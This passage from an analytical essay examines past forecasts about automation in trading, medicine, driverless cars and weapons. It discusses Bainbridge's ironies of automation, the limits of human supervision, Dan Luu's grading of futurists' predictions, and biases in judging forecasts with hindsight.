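| Missile defence at sea | Radar data, then a gun | A missed missile can sink the ship | The crew, and anyone the gun hits by mistake | Few kinds of object to tell apart | On the loop |
| Driverless taxis | Physical, but mapped in advance | Injuries, though the car can often stop | Passengers and other road users | Standard, except at roadworks and accidents | In the loop for some unusual situations |
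| Diagnosis and treatment | Records are digital, patients are not | Often permanent | Patients | Guidelines with many exceptions | In the loop |
| Airstrikes | Physical, and the enemy hides | Deaths | Civilians and friendly troops | The law requires judgement | In the loop |

Share trading suits automation on all four measures: it is digital, most errors are small, the firm that makes them usually pays, and every order follows the same rules. These conditions can matter more than speed. Companies that make small loans do not compete over microseconds, but one still completed more than 90% of its loans without human involvement.

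The need for speed can also by itself lead people to automate a decision when the alternative is defeat. The Phalanx gun operates in the physical world and its mistakes can kill, but its crew has about five seconds to stop a missile. Navies therefore let the gun fire on its own decades before hospitals let any program make a diagnosis alone.

The inequality works less well for medicine. AI made fewer errors than doctors on simulated patients, so *m* − *h* is negative, which implies that hospitals should use AI even if speed is worth nothing. They mostly still leave the decision to a doctor because of law, habit and the shortage of evidence from real patients. In war, *b* raises a different problem because the people who suffer from a mistaken attack are often foreign civilians. An army that counted only its own costs would hand over decisions to machines too readily. Laws, courts and public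 opinion make armies count more of the costs to others.

Digital settings also seem easier to forecast. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensing averaged 95% accuracy and those about weapons fired at visible targets averaged 50%.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Forecasters who imagined people leaving a system rarely asked what the remaining people would do. Lisanne Bainbridge had answered that question more than twenty years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial control rooms and also used examples from aircraft cockpits.

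Her central irony is that designers automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave the operators whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. Those are usually the hard parts. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and both tasks become harder because of the automation:

- **Attention fades.** Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.
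- **Skills fade.** An experienced operator who only watches gradually becomes an inexperienced one. But when the machine fails, something unusual is probably happening, so the operator needs more skill than usual.
- **Knowledge of the situation is missing.** Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly has no such time.
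- **Checking is impossible.** If a computer decides faster than a person and considers more factors, the person can't check each decision as it happens. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated system had often run it by hand, so with their skills the problem would not show until they retired. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most spending on training.

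The cases fit her account well. The Google employee who searched his bag while his car was travelling at 65 miles an hour had stopped watching the road. Patriot crews had seconds to decide whether a computer was wrong. Knight Capital's staff could switch off their trading system but did not know what it was doing.

She recommended that a system shut itself down automatically if stopping is simple and does little harm. Trading halts do this, and a driverless taxi that can stop and ask for advice comes close. An aircraft in flight can't stop, which is one reason the Boeing 737 MAX crews were in a difficult position. She wrote that if a failure happens too fast for people to respond, the automatic response must be reliable. If nobody can build a reliable response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the system.

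Later research supports her on supervision. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to find where the ironies persisted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of 41 government policies requiring people to oversee algorithms, which found that people largely can't provide the required oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising AI agents itself weakens the skills that supervisors need.

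In Microsoft's 2026 medical study, AI's advantage was 47 percentage points on very hard cases and 33 on more typical emergency ones. This does not fit the idea that machines take the easy work and leave people the hard work, which implies that AI's advantage should be largest on ordinary cases. Bainbridge was writing about machines that followed rules their designers had worked out, so unusual cases fell to people. A system that has learned from millions of documents may know more about a rare disease than a family doctor does. People may still have to examine the patient, notice that something is missing from the notes, and take responsibility.

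### Luu's study of futurists

In 2022 Dan Luu, a software engineer, published a study of which methods had led futurists to accurate predictions. He graded everyone on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old and definite enough to judge. He scored Ray Kurzweil at 7% on a list of predictions that Kurzweil's admirers had scored at 86%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu couldn't grade several others because their predictions were too vague or mostly about the distant future.

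Since nobody on the list had done well, Luu added people he remembered as accurate. The programmer Steve Yegge scored about 50% on nine predictions from 2004. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims. Luu also praised internal memos by Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, though they gave too few dates to be scored.

Luu found that the poor predictors applied one or two big ideas to everything, knew their subjects superficially, felt certain that exponential growth would continue, and did not study their past mistakes. The better predictors knew their subjects in detail and criticised their own past predictions.

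Some of his examples closely resemble mistakes in the sample. Kaku, like the Pentagon's planners, expected computers based on light, molecules or DNA to replace ordinary chips. Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would become cheaper, but concluded that homes would have a huge number of them. IBM likewise correctly predicted that trading would become more automated, but drew the wrong conclusion about traders.

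The sample only partly supports his advice about knowledge. Urmson and Shladover both knew driverless cars extremely well, but Urmson expected them on sale far too soon and Shladover expected driverless taxis far too late. Sellers generally understood their products better than outsiders, but only one of their seven scored forecasts was correct. Knowing how a machine works is useful, but forecasters cannot predict from that alone what customers, regulators or armies will do with it.

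Caplan's method of betting against bold claims suits the sample better. Kenneth Anderson did much the same when he rejected Pike's ten-year timetable. However, Luu noted that someone who only does this will never predict a large change until it is nearly certain. Luu also warned that his comparison could be biased because he chose the accurate predictors from memory.

### Objections to finding patterns in hindsight

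Anyone who already knows how forecasts turned out can sort them until the groups seem meaningful. This is a serious problem here because the sorting took judgement. The clearest numerical result is that dated forecasts extending a working technology came true more often than other dated forecasts. A gap at least that large in their favour would appear by chance about one time in twenty. But there were eight kinds of inference to test, and if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one would pass such a test by luck is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about one in three.

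Evidence from outside the sample is therefore more convincing than the counts. Bainbridge wrote decades before most of these cases, so she could not have fitted her ideas to them. The rail gun and 1960s missile defence are separate examples of the errors about demonstrations and schedules.

Future results will provide a better test. In September 2026, the Air Force planned to have at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2032. If schedules for new machines are usually too optimistic, it will probably miss that date. If working technologies usually spread, the electronic share of trading in American corporate bonds should keep rising from about half.

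Some forecasts also copied others. Kurzweil repeated Project Alpha's, and the Pentagon's estimate of the brain's speed matches Hans Moravec's. Weighting each source equally reduces the problem. The 13 forecasts that extended a working technology come from six sources. On average, 64% of each source's forecasts came true in full, almost the same as the 62% for the 13 counted individually. The ten forecasts based on schedules come from only four sources, and only the 2005 roadmap had any that came true in full.

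The bias from choosing famous forecasts is harder to correct. People remember bold predictions that failed, which makes inferences from demonstrations and computing power look worse. They may remember Sharkey or Anderson and Waxman because they were right, which makes expecting gradual change look better. A few forgotten forecasts could change the results. Adding two correct forecasts based on demonstrations would raise that group's success rate from none out of six to two out of eight, or 25%, slightly above the rate for all dated forecasts.

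A sample of forecasts also leaves out developments that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti admit that their study has the same gap, and they consider failing to foresee a technology just as serious as making a false prediction.

### Which patterns survive

The case for distrusting schedules for new machines is the strongest, because it has the most support from outside the sample and the errors have good explanations. The case for distrusting demonstrations is similar, but the numbers supporting it are weaker. A technology that works usually spreads, but its users and costs are a better basis for predicting when than extrapolating a trend.

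Automating a task is poor evidence that a job will disappear unless the task is nearly the whole job. The argument that machines will take over decisions because they are faster holds where the first to act wins and mistakes do little harm, or where waiting for a person means losing anyway. Adding years to a forecast to allow for law, budgets and habit is sensible in peacetime, but the evidence does not establish how many to add.

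The sample does not show that people who expected gradual change forecast better than others. Forecasters who reasoned from computing power got their dates wrong, but computing power was a better guide to what machines would eventually be able to do than most of their critics expected.
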